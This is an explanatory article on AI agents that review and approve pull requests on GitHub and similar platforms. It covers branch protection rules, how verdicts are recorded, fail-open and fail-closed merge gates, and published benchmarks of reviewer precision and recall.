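# AI agents that review and approve pull requests in GitHub Actions: how they work, how reliable they are, and what happens when no person checks

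## What is an AI pull-request reviewer, and why are teams letting it approve changes?

An AI pull-request reviewer is a language model with tools for reading and searching code. It reports problems it finds in a pull request, which is a set of edits that someone submits for review before they join a software project's main code. On GitHub, where many software teams keep their code, the reviewer posts its comments in the same thread that human colleagues use.

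Until September 2026, the AI reviewers from GitHub and from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, commented on changes and left the decision to a person. Both companies have since released features, still in testing as of November 2026, that let an agent approve a change. A team can configure its settings so that this approval is the last requirement for merging. The approval is unattended when nobody reads the change or the review before the code is merged.

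### One change, from branch to merge

*AI in the PR review loop*, an Anthropic guide for engineering teams, gives a made-up example of an insurer that wants its customer portal to show people the status of their claims. A developer starts a branch, a separate line of work that begins as a copy of the main code, and adds the new panel there, saving each step as a commit. When the panel seems ready, the developer opens a pull request, and GitHub displays the diff, which shows the lines the change adds and removes.

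Opening the pull request is what GitHub calls an event, which can start automated jobs on a service called GitHub Actions. A team lists the jobs and the event that starts them in a workflow, a file in the repository (the project's store of code and history). According to GitHub's documentation, each job runs its steps in order on a server called a runner. A step is either a script the team has written or an "action", a reusable component that somebody else may have published. The insurer's workflow would probably build the portal and run its tests, a routine that developers call continuous integration, or CI.

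Every job produces a check run, an automated result attached to a commit. GitHub's *Status checks* lists the possible conclusions, among them success, failure, neutral, skipped and timed out. After a failure, someone usually has to look into the details before the change can proceed.

During the review that follows, anyone who can read the repository may comment on the diff. A reviewer who submits a formal review chooses to comment, approve or request changes, the three options listed in GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. A workflow or the agent maker's own service starts the reviewer agent at this point. Each problem the agent reports is called a finding, and in the insurer's case it posts three. The first is that the panel fetches data every time the page redraws, although the project's written plan calls for caching because an older internal system accepts only 50 requests a second. The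 second is that an error message writes the policyholder's name into a log. The third, which the agent marks as a "nit", or minor point, is that no test covers a paid claim that lacks an expected date. The guide points out that the first finding depends on the written plan, which a reviewer looking only at the diff would not see.

The developer fixes the code and pushes new commits, and the checks run again. The branch rules in the repository's settings determine whether the pull request can then be merged into the main code. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the main rules. A team can require a certain number of approving reviews, or approval from a code owner, the person or team listed as responsible for the files in question. It can also require particular checks to pass, and have GitHub cancel an approval when later commits change the diff. By default, the repository's administrators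 can merge without meeting these requirements, but the team can choose to apply the rules to them too.

Someone usually merges a pull request by hand, but a team can turn on automatic merging, which makes GitHub merge it as soon as it meets all requirements. With that setting on, giving the final approval in practice merges the code.

### The writer, the reviewer and the merge rule

Writing a change, reviewing it and applying the merge rule are separate jobs that are easy to confuse. One agent may write the change and another may review it. The merge rule is a setting, not an agent. It checks whether certain approvals and check results exist, but doesn't assess whether they were deserved.

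The same software can both write code and review it. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes an action that runs Claude Code, the company's coding agent, inside a workflow. If a developer mentions the agent in a comment, it can edit the code and push commits. The team can also give it a standing prompt that runs on any GitHub event. The release notes in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code-action v1* give the example of a one-line instruction to review a pull request for security issues.

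Claude Ship, which Anthropic announced in November 2026, splits the work among separate parts. Code Review reads the pull request and posts findings. PR Steward pushes commits to repair failing checks, resolve merge conflicts and act on feedback, but it cannot approve or merge. Claude Approvals applies a policy file that the team keeps in the repository, and either approves the change or leaves it for a person.

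Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* describes a case in which an Anthropic customer misread a documentation page that implied an administrator's key could retrieve certain usage data. A product manager asked Claude Tag, another Anthropic tool, whether a fix was under way, and it opened a pull request with the correction. Code Review found nothing that should block the change, a documentation reviewer signed off, and the change passed Claude Approvals and merged that evening. Anthropic's software therefore wrote the correction, reviewed it and applied the approval policy. The repository's own branch rules still governed the merge, since Claude Ship works within them.

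Anthropic's guide warns that requiring a certain number of approvals does not guarantee a human decision, because GitHub can count a bot's approving review towards the total. It advises teams that want a person in the loop to require approval from code owners, give every file an owner, make sure the owners are people, and keep the owners' credentials away from agents. A team may have written its "one approval required" rule when only colleagues could approve. Once an administrator turns on agent approvals, an agent's approval can satisfy that rule without anyone having edited it.

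Researchers run into the same difficulty when they try to count reviews. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests in public GitHub projects and reported that 40.1% of those written by agents had no reviewer except the developer who had started the agent; the comparable share for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work.

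### More code than reviewers can read

Teams usually let agents approve changes because code now arrives faster than people can read it. Meta, which reviews code in its own system and calls a proposed change a diff, has published detailed figures on this. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines in each diff merged by a person grew by 105.9% over one year. Diffs per developer per month rose by 51%, and the paper attributes more than 80% of that rise to AI agents. Together, the two growth rates imply about three times as many lines per developer, but this is a rough estimate because the first figure excludes diffs merged by automation. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. The paper's authors all work at Meta and use these numbers to justify building an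 automated approval system, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But the numbers are specific, and an outside study of another firm found a similar pattern.

That study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), used the records of a mid-sized business-software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, 2.09 times as many. These figures are based on the 564 developers with at least three active months.

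How much of this increase AI caused is less certain. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI increased output by a factor of 1.46, which is lower than the raw doubling because it excludes trends that affected the whole company. They regard the firm as an upper bound because it was keen on AI and did not limit how much its developers could spend on it. Whatever the cause, the load on each reviewer roughly doubled, because the company's total volume of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the pool of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the doubling understates the increase in how much reviewers had to read.

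The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests with at least one human review dropped from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share a person approved without comment stayed at around half. A reviewer with twice as many pull requests has less time to read each one carefully, although a silent approval can still follow a careful reading. A fair comparison is therefore between an agent's approvals and the ones busy people actually give.

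The pressure on reviewers is well documented at particular firms, but teams respond to it in different ways, and it does not show that human review is collapsing everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Among pull requests in which the paper's methods found no trace of AI authorship, about 80% had a formal review by someone other than the author, much as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap vanishes when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it. Agarwal and colleagues found that human review of agent-written pull requests became more common. In their sample, over half of the merged agent-written pull requests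 had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share was approaching the roughly 14% that is normal for human-written ones.

### From comments to approvals

An AI reviewer that only comments may find bugs and speed up human review, but it does little to shorten the queue because every pull request still waits for a person. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported that the company's code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year, and that its new reviewer had raised the share of pull requests with substantive comments from 16% to 54%. The company said approval was "still a human call". Eight months later, it was selling a tool that approves pull requests, and it explained that approval had become the bottleneck on a team where Claude writes most of the code.

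The makers argue for sorting changes by risk, so that AI can approve the low-risk ones and people can focus on the rest. A corrected sentence in the documentation needs less scrutiny than a change to the login system, and time spent reviewing the first leaves a person with less attention for the second. Cubic, a smaller vendor whose reviewer can also submit approvals on GitHub, suggests in its documentation that documentation updates, test-only changes and small configuration edits are candidates for AI approval. Adams and colleagues similarly argue that people at Meta should concentrate on the changes that need judgement.

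But review has always had purposes besides catching defects. Agarwal and colleagues list several from earlier research, including sharing knowledge, training newcomers and keeping a team aware of what its members are doing. An agent's approval does none of this for the people on the team, even when the agent is right about the code. In the blog posts and forum threads the researchers collected, practitioners disagreed about whether review is the bottleneck and whether it can be done without people. The argument for risk sorting is strongest for changes that nobody would have learned much from, and it assumes that the sorting is reliable.

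The products moved from commenting to approving in about eighteen months:

- Before 2025: bots that run tests, update dependencies or suggest edits already post in pull-request threads alongside people, as Agarwal and colleagues note.
- 19 May 2025: Anthropic creates the public repository for its Claude Code action, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.
- 9 March 2026: Anthropic releases Code Review as a research preview; it posts findings and does not approve.
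- 1 September 2026: administrators can let Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, give approvals that count towards the required number, as GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announces.
- 23 November 2026: Anthropic introduces Claude Ship, with Claude Approvals in beta.

Copilot was not necessarily first, since cubic's documentation is undated. The makers are cautious. At its September release, Copilot's approval feature was a public preview, off by default, and administrators could restrict it to certain file paths. Anthropic recommends that most customers start Claude Approvals in a mode that only observes, and ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes Anthropic's warning that the product "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

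As evidence in favour, Anthropic reports that its Claude Code team merged more than twice as many pull requests between June and September 2026, while the share later undone fell by over 40%. Nobody outside the company has checked those figures, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026). Anthropic also describes Claude's review as one part of a broader process on that team, so the result cannot be credited to the agent alone. According to the product's documentation, as The Tech Portal reports it, customers can nevertheless have a pull request merged without any person touching it by combining a suitable policy with GitHub's automatic merging.

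## What counts as approve, unclear or reject?

Automatic merging depends on the approvals and check results that GitHub records, but an agent can leave the result of its review in up to four places, and these results can conflict. Two of the places are the formal review and the conclusion of the check run. Many agents also produce structured output, a fixed set of fields that another program can read, and almost all write a comment in prose.

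In a programming tutorial from freeCodeCamp, the reviewer is a script that asks Claude for a verdict of pass, warn or fail and posts it as a comment. The script then ends normally whatever the verdict was, so GitHub marks the job as a success even when the verdict is "fail", unless the team adds another step to the workflow. The job does fail if the call to Claude breaks down, because the script then exits with an error. The green tick or red cross on this check therefore shows whether the script ran without an error, not whether Claude passed the code.

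### Three-way sorting in research and in products

The closest research match to a three-way scheme is in *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026), which asked language models to judge changes proposed for Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written so that a computer can check the proofs. Every change had already passed the automated build checks, so the models had to judge whether the library's maintainers would accept it. Each model filled in a form with an overall verdict of merge-ready, not merge-ready or uncertain. A fourth label, invalid, covered forms that a program could not read, forms with missing fields, and answers that exceeded the time limit. The paper treats "uncertain" as a decision not to commit and "invalid" as a technical failure, but counts both as errors in its accuracy scores.

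Products draw the lines in different places. In freeCodeCamp's tutorial, "warn" marks a suspicious change. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the internet infrastructure company's own reviewer, which uses its middle level for changes with several worrying findings but no critical one. Meta's automated reviewer has no middle level. Adams and colleagues explain that it accepts a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10, and otherwise rejects it. A person at Meta therefore has to review doubtful changes as well as bad ones.

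A model that cannot decide, a suspicious change and a change with several warnings are different situations, and there is no common standard for which of them count as approve, unclear or reject. The table below offers one way to classify them, based on the makers' documentation and the scheme in *MathlibPR*.

| Where the result sits | Approve | Unclear | Reject | Effect on merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
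| Formal review | An approving review of the latest commit | A comment-only review, no review, or an approval of an older commit | A review that requests changes | Counts if the branch rules require reviews |
| Check run | Success, if the team has tied success to the verdict | Neutral, skipped, timed out or missing | Failure, if a finding caused it | Counts if the branch rules require this check; neutral does not block |
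| Structured output | A valid verdict such as "pass" | "Uncertain" or "warn", unreadable output, or no findings and no verdict | "Fail", or at least one finding that someone should fix before merging | None until a program reads it |
| Prose comment | A plain statement that the change is ready | "No issues found", mixed advice, or a hand-over to a person | A plain statement that the change should not merge | None |

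When the places disagree, a cautious reader lets any rejection of the latest commit outweigh an approval elsewhere. If there is no such rejection, the result is an approval if the reviewer explicitly approved the latest commit, and unclear otherwise. GitHub does not apply this rule itself, so an agent's approving review still counts even if its text describes a serious bug.

The prose deserves the least weight of the four. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) argues that people who work with agents should trust observable evidence over an agent's closing statement. A comment that ends "ready to merge" is such a statement. A program that searches comments for those words could also match "not ready to merge".

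### How a result ends up unclear

Some results are unclear because the reviewer neither approves nor rejects the change, which may be deliberate. The documentation for Cline, a coding agent, describes a workflow in which one job runs the agent with read-only access and saves its review to a file. A second job always posts that file as a plain comment, so nothing the agent writes can approve the pull request. Claude Approvals, described earlier, hands a change over to a person when the team's policy does not allow it to approve. An "uncertain" verdict also counts as unclear, and it often comes with reasons that a person can follow up. In the Mathlib test, Claude Code raised a concern about documentation in 86.1% of its uncertain verdicts and about naming in more than 40%.

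Other reviews fail before they produce a usable answer. Cloudflare's reviewer divides the work among several specialist agents. Each has five minutes, or ten if it checks code quality, and the system aborts every remaining session after 25 minutes. Once an organisation reaches its monthly spending limit for Code Review, Anthropic skips the review and posts a comment explaining why.

A review can also fail because the AI's output is unreadable. In the Mathlib test, most of Claude Code's finished but invalid answers were nearly complete forms with formatting errors. The freeCodeCamp reviewer limits Claude's answer to 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, so a long list of findings could be cut off and become unreadable. Its script then substitutes a "fail" verdict and a finding that validation failed. That is a safe default, but it means a count of "fail" verdicts can include unreadable answers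 as well as bad code.

A review can also finish successfully but cover an outdated version of the code. Anthropic lets a team choose whether reviews run when the pull request opens, after every push, or only on request. Under the first setting, a later commit gets no new review unless someone asks for one. A push during a review causes a smaller problem, since some findings may then refer to lines that no longer exist. Anthropic lists those findings under a separate heading in the review text.

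An unclear result caused by a timeout may need only another run. If the agent's verdict is uncertain, a person needs to review the pull request, since rerunning the agent until it approves would defeat the purpose of the review.

### Why no findings is not approval

A review without findings should not count as an approval if the reviewer was told to look for bugs, because that reviewer has not judged whether the project wants the change. In the Mathlib test, all the code passed the build, but maintainers still sent much of it back for revision or never merged it.

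The agent may also have looked for only some kinds of problems or read only part of the change. By default, Anthropic's Code Review looks for bugs that would break the running product and does not report missing tests. Teams can tell it to post no findings for certain files, such as code that another program generated. Cloudflare removes several kinds of file from the diff before its agents review it, including lock files, which record the exact versions of outside software that a project uses. The freeCodeCamp script passes on only the first 4,000 characters of a diff, so a "pass" on a longer diff applies only to those characters.

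Finally, an empty report may come from a review that went wrong. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested ten systems on 265 cases and counted every empty report as a miss, whatever its cause, along with errors and incomplete runs. Nine systems completed every case, and the tenth, from Anthropic, completed 260. This scoring works in a test because the designers know which vulnerability the agent should find. A team reviewing new code doesn't know which bugs are there, and even a completed review can miss one, as the next section shows.

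### Claude Code Review's neutral check and its counts

The check run from Anthropic's Code Review always ends neutral, so it never blocks a merge, according to the product's documentation, *Code Review*. The result is the same whether the agents find a serious bug or nothing at all, and also when the review fails or times out. Making this check required therefore only ensures that the check run finishes.

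The useful information is in the details of the check run. The agents give each finding one of three severity levels: "Important" for a bug to fix before merging, "nit" for a minor issue, and "pre-existing" for a bug that was in the code before this change. The last line of the details gives the number of findings at each level in a form that programs can read, for example `{"normal": 2, "nit": 1, "pre_existing": 0}`, where `normal` means Important. The insurer's pull request from the first section would produce these counts if the missing cache and the policyholder's name in the log both ranked as Important.

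A team that wants the findings to affect merging has to write a small job that reads the finding counts and passes or fails as a required check. The job uses GitHub's command-line tool to list the check runs on a commit, picks the one named "Claude Code Review", and extracts the counts from its text. This is more reliable than counting comments on the diff, because GitHub sometimes rejects a comment on a line that has moved, but the check run still lists the finding.

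The counts depend on the team's instructions. A team can redefine Important for its repository in a file called REVIEW.md, and Anthropic suggests a much narrower definition for documentation or prototypes. The same bug could therefore count as `normal` in one repository and `nit` in another.

### Gates that fail open and gates that fail closed

A gate also needs a rule for reviews that produce no usable counts. If it fails open, it lets the change proceed; if it fails closed, it holds the change back. The rest of the decision is the same for both:

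1. Wait for the Claude Code Review check run on the latest commit to finish, up to a set time limit.
2. If the check run is missing, reports a failure or has no readable counts, treat the result as unclear.
3. If `normal` is above zero, hold the change.
4. If `normal` is zero, let the change go on to the other merge requirements.
5. If the result is unclear, a fail-open gate lets the change go on, and a fail-closed gate holds it until a new review succeeds or a person decides.

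Anthropic's reviews take 20 minutes on average, so a fail-open gate that stops waiting after five minutes would let most changes through before their reviews finished. The table shows what each gate does in five harder cases.

| Case | Gate that fails open | Gate that fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| The review times out | Proceeds | Held |
| The organisation has reached its spending limit, so no review runs | Proceeds | Held |
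| A review finds two Important bugs, then the developer pushes a commit that nobody asks the agent to review | Proceeds, even if both bugs remain | Held, even if both are fixed |
| Anthropic changes the format of the counts, and the gate can no longer read them | Every change proceeds | Every change is held |
| The change touches only files that the agent has instructions to skip, so all counts are zero | Proceeds | Proceeds |

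In the third case, the fail-open gate lets a developer clear a bad result by pushing any new commit. If the gate used the older commit's counts instead, it would still block the change after the developer had fixed the bugs. The team needs a new review for each commit, which Anthropic's setting for reviews after every push provides at a higher cost.

The fourth case is realistic. Anthropic's documentation gave the title of a failed review as "Code review encountered an error" on 26 August 2026 and as "Code review failed" by 24 October. A gate that looked for the old wording would have stopped recognising failed reviews when the title changed. People notice a change of format quickly if the gate fails closed, because nothing merges, but they may not notice for weeks if it fails open.

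Neither gate catches the fifth case, because the counts are valid and the review did what the team asked. Either gate would need another rule that compares the changed files with the list of files to skip.

The Mathlib results show how much this choice can matter. Xie and colleagues gave Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, 1,000 changes. Maintainers had accepted half of them in the form shown. When given the most information, Codex judged 8.3% not merge-ready and Claude Code 8.5%. A fail-open gate, which holds only those changes, would have released about 92% with either agent. A gate that released only the changes judged merge-ready would have let through 87.5% with Codex but 30.4% with Claude Code, because 17.3% of Claude Code's answers were uncertain and 43.8% were invalid. The test used models from earlier in 2026 and a fixed time limit, so the rates may not hold for current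 products.

Failing open is reasonable when a person still has to approve the change, because a broken review then deprives the team only of the agent's advice. Anthropic designed Code Review for that situation. If an agent's approval is the last requirement, a gate that fails open can let through code that neither a person nor an agent has reviewed. A gate that fails closed can stop all merging during an outage at the agent's provider. Code Review also does not automatically review pull requests from forks, which are separate copies of a repository that outside contributors often work in, so a fail-closed gate would hold each of those until someone with write access requested a review.

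### Copilot's assessment and its approval

A required approval fails closed without extra code. If the agent crashes, it submits no approval, so the pull request stays one approval short of the number required. This is one practical difference between the two kinds of positive result Copilot can give.

The weaker one is the approval assessment, which has appeared in the overview comment of every Copilot review since September 2026. It gives Copilot's assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, and GitHub states that this alone does not count towards merge requirements. The stronger one is the formal approval, which counts once administrators have allowed it. A later section covers who can turn this on and for which files.

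In the three-way reading, a positive assessment and a formal approval both count as "approve", but only the approval can help a change to merge. A change can have a positive assessment without a formal approval in two ways. Copilot may assess a change as ready in a repository where it has no permission to approve, so a person still has to act. Or Copilot may approve a change before the developer pushes another commit. GitHub then dismisses the approval, but the comment with the positive assessment may still be in the thread, and someone skimming the conversation could think it covers the new code.

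GitHub says new commits dismiss Copilot's approval just as they would a human reviewer's. For human approvals, dismissal is a branch rule that a team has to switch on, so teams that rely on it should check that it is on. Anthropic advises teams to dismiss approvals when new commits arrive.

### Cloudflare's rules for approving and blocking

Cloudflare has published the rules its AI reviewer uses to turn findings into a verdict. The reviewer runs on GitLab, a competitor of GitHub where pull requests are called merge requests. Up to seven specialist agents label their findings critical, warning or suggestion. A finding is critical if attackers could exploit it or it would cause an outage, and a warning if it is a measurable regression or a concrete risk. A coordinating agent then removes duplicates, drops speculative findings and picks one of four decisions.

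| What the coordinator finds | Cloudflare's decision | Action on GitLab | Three-way reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only trivial suggestions | Approved | Approves | Approve |
| Only suggestions, or some warnings with no risk to running services | Approved with comments | Approves | Approve |
| Several warnings that together suggest a pattern of risk | Minor issues | Withdraws the agent's earlier approval | Unclear |
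| A critical finding or a risk to running services | Significant concerns | Requests changes and blocks the merge | Reject |

Cloudflare says its rules lean towards approval, and a single warning in an otherwise clean change does not block it. A gate that blocks any pull request with an Important finding from Claude Code Review is likely to be stricter. Cloudflare's system might treat the missing cache in the insurer's pull request as a lone warning and let the change merge with a comment, whereas the Claude gate would block it if the agent ranked the missing cache as Important. Depending on the system, an approval may therefore mean that there are no known problems or only that none is serious enough to stop the merge.

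Cloudflare calls its rules strict, but a language model judges when "some warnings" amount to a pattern of risk. Developers' replies also affect the outcome. If a developer answers a finding with "won't fix", the system treats it as resolved in the next review, so an approval can mean that the problem is still there and the developer has decided to accept it.

A human reviewer can override the result by commenting "break glass", which forces an approval whatever the agents found. The system checks for this comment before the review starts, so an outage at a model provider doesn't prevent an urgent fix. Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, engineers used the override 288 times, on 0.6% of merge requests. These approvals reflect a person's decision, so a team that studies its agent's verdicts should count them separately.

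One of the specialist agents checks changes against Cloudflare's engineering standards. According to Reimann in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, most departures from a standard produce only a recommendation. The agent withholds approval or blocks the merge only if the change breaks a rule marked "MUST" in a standard that the company has chosen to enforce. Reimann writes in the opening paragraph that the agent "blocked 16,000 merges", but later gives almost 16,000 as the number of violations, out of close to 230,000, that caused it to withhold approval. One merge request can contain several violations, and withholding approval is a weaker step than blocking a merge, so the agent may have blocked well under 16,000 merges.

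## How often is the reviewer right?

Teams need to know how often an agent's approvals are correct. Most published tests measure only what share of known problems the agent reports and what share of its reports are real.

Suppose a pull request contains five real problems and the agent posts four findings. Three of the findings describe real problems, and one is a false alarm. The agent's precision, the share of its findings that are real, is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the real problems that it reports, is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

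The F-score combines precision and recall. The usual version, F1, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 67% here. F1 stays close to the lower of the two figures, so an agent can't score well by posting one safe finding or by flagging every line. A more general version adds a weight, β, giving (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall). Setting β to 2 favours recall and lowers the example's score to 62.5%, while setting β to 0.5 favours precision and raises the score to 71%.

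An agent's maker can trade precision for recall by changing the agent's instructions. OpenAI did this by telling its Codex reviewer to share as many findings as possible instead of only the most critical and certain problems. A precision figure is therefore of little use without the recall figure.

### Good findings and good verdicts

Approval is a single decision about a whole change, and the agent can err by approving a defective change or rejecting a sound one. Precision and recall don't determine either error rate.

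In the example above, the agent missed two of the five problems. If one of the three it found was serious, it would still correctly reject the change. If five pull requests each contained one serious problem and the agent found three of them, its recall would again be 60%, but it would approve two defective changes. Similarly, a false alarm can cause the agent to reject a sound change, but it does not alter the verdict when it appears among three real findings.

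A test of a reviewer's verdicts needs both sound and defective changes, and a trustworthy decision on each. The Mathlib test in the previous section mixed accepted and unaccepted changes and took the maintainers' decisions as the right answers. But maintainers don't always agree with earlier decisions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written pull requests for *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the maintainers also reviewed human-written solutions that the projects had already merged, without knowing who had written what, and approved only 68% of them.

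METR used that 68% as its baseline because an AI-written change was unlikely to do better than code the projects had already accepted. The figure means that an agent could disagree with a human reviewer fairly often without being worse at the job. Human reviewers don't necessarily get a third of their verdicts wrong, because the maintainers' decisions were hypothetical and project standards may have changed since the original merges.

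### GitHub's ReviewBench

In October 2026, GitHub released a detailed test of AI code reviewers' findings. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes it as an open benchmark, a standard test that outsiders can also run. The software company LangChain had published a different benchmark, also called ReviewBench, in July. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* explains how GitHub's version works.

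Every agent reviews the same 219 pull requests, which come from 187 public repositories and cover 19 programming languages. The mix of languages and repository sizes follows GitHub as a whole, but the designers deliberately included fewer tiny, single-file edits and more substantial changes, where review matters most.

GitHub calls its list of known problems the golden set. To build it, GitHub gathered candidates from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, merged duplicates, and then assessed every candidate against the same criteria.

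The benchmark reports precision, recall and F1 in two versions. The "grounded" version credits only findings that match the golden set, while the "augmented" version also credits other findings that an AI judge accepts as valid. If an agent posts eight findings, five match the golden set, and the judge accepts two of the other three, grounded precision is 5 out of 8 (62.5%) and augmented precision is 7 out of 8 (87.5%). The increase is justified only if the judge was right about those two findings.

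GitHub uses grounded recall as its main measure for comparing agents, which makes sense because it tests every agent against the same list of problems. But the list contains only problems that people, tools or AI models have already found. A bug they all missed doesn't lower any agent's score, so measured recall is probably higher than recall of all the bugs in the code. Candidate problems from AI models could also tilt the list towards bugs that such models find easily, as a later section discusses.

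The choice of larger changes probably has the opposite effect. A separate study, described below, found that AI reviewers miss more in large changes, so an agent may do better on a team's everyday small edits than on ReviewBench. Those small edits are also the ones a team is most likely to let an agent approve.

GitHub sells one of the products that its benchmark ranks. Outsiders can inspect the test data, reproduce the results and enter their own agents, so the benchmark is easier to check than a private one. Entrants first try their agent on 25 pull requests, then run it three times on the full set. After an agent's first entry, a new score appears on the leaderboard only if it beats the old one. If scores vary by chance, an agent's published score will tend to rise with repeated entries even if the agent hasn't improved.

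ReviewBench also measures which problems an agent finds rather than which pull requests it approves. A high score indicates that the agent reports many of the known problems, but it does not measure how many sound changes the agent would block or how many defective ones it would approve.

### Several reviewers on one change

Separate runs of the same model can find different bugs, and so can models from different companies. GitHub therefore redesigned Copilot's reviews to combine the findings of several AI reviewers. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, GitHub tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on ReviewBench with a budget of $3 per review. Together the two models caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%.

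At an equal budget, the improvement is worthwhile but modest. If the test contained 200 critical bugs, the improvement would mean catching about ten more. The two models together still missed about a third of the critical bugs that GitHub knew about.

Copilot offers the combined reviews in three tiers. The table gives GitHub's own figures, as Help Net Security reports them.

| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
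|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers | Four, which vote | Three, plus one that checks their findings | Eight across three models, plus one that checks and combines |
| Estimated recall | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Precision | Below 75% | 75% | Below 75% |
| Findings per review | Just over one | Just over one | About two |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |
| Median time | About 4 minutes | About 4 minutes | 12 minutes |

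Max catches ten percentage points more of the issues than Lite but costs about 42 times as much. A thousand reviews cost $190 with Lite and $7,900 with Max. GitHub intends Lite for checks while a developer is still working and Max for a last pass before merging. GitHub's *Copilot code review effort levels are generally available* (2026), which announced the earlier versions of Lite and Balanced in August, says that an organisation can set a default level for its repositories to inherit. Before relying on a review, a team should therefore check which tier produced it.

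Lite publishes a finding when enough of its four reviewers report the same issue. Suppose, hypothetically, that each reviewer independently has a 50% chance of noticing a certain bug and a 10% chance of raising a certain false alarm. If one report is enough, the bug appears in 94% of reviews and the false alarm in 34%. Those figures fall to 69% and 5% if two reviewers must agree, and to 31% and 0.4% if three must agree. Requiring agreement removes most false alarms, but a strict threshold also discards bugs that only one reviewer noticed. Real reviewers are less independent than this, particularly when they run on the same model, so the benefit is smaller in practice.

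Balanced and Max use an additional AI reviewer to check the findings, and it can open files outside the diff. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. Another file showed that the app already handled this case, which gave Copilot a reason to drop the warning. Augment Code, a competitor, describes a similar step in its guide to Anthropic's Code Review, where agents check each candidate finding against how the code actually behaves before posting it. According to the guide, each review costs 15 to 25 dollars.

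GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, including some from outside the company, and Max on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft. The samples are so large that chance explains little of the results. But Max reviewed different code from different developers, which could account for part of its lead over Balanced.

Even a sample of 1.4 million pull requests doesn't show what the agents missed, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in it. In an earlier live experiment, GitHub compared a combined Lite review with the single reviewer then in use. Help Net Security reports that GitHub measured recall by how much additional human review was still necessary. Recall measured this way rose by 13.6%, and the cost per review fell by 8%. The rise is relative, so a recall of 50%, for example, would become about 57%. A bug that both Copilot and the human reviewers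 overlooked would not count against Copilot. The method also needs people who still review the code, so a team that stops reading changes can't repeat the measurement.

### Tests from outside GitHub

Most other published scores come from companies that sell AI reviewers. Qodo, one of these companies, acknowledges in *AI code review benchmarks* that the publisher's own product often wins. DeepSource, another vendor, reports in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* that the reviewer Greptile scored 82% in its maker's test but 45% in a test by Augment Code that used the same repositories.

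Augment Code's December 2025 test covered seven products and 50 pull requests, and the company's own product came first. Claude Code found about half of the known issues (51% recall), but Augment counted only 23% of its comments as correct (its precision). OpenAI's Codex found fewer of the issues, with 29% recall, but its precision was 68%. Anthropic released its Code Review product three months later, so the Claude figures don't describe what customers use now.

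Some testers plant bugs in good code so that they know what the reviewer should find. Qodo had a language model insert bugs into 100 real pull requests, producing 580 issues. DeepSource objects that there is no evidence these bugs are as subtle as the ones people write. Academic researchers have tried checking real changes by hand instead. For *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Code Review*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) verified 1,000 pull requests, but their results cover only models from 2025 or earlier.

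*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a current independent benchmark. Most of its authors work at Martian, which funds and maintains it. Two others work at Greptile and Augment Code, whose products it ranks, and part of the test builds on data those two companies had released. The authors disclose this and say they audited and revised the data first.

In the first half of CodeReviewBench, experts labelled 136 issues in 50 pull requests. The typical commercial reviewer had a precision of 44.5% and a recall of 46.7% on these. The second half uses more than 500,000 public pull requests and counts a finding as useful if the developer acted on it. Between 21 March and 20 April 2026, cubic had the highest precision in this half, at 75.5%. CodeRabbit had the highest recall, at 49.9%, which means it caught about half of the issues that developers went on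 to address.

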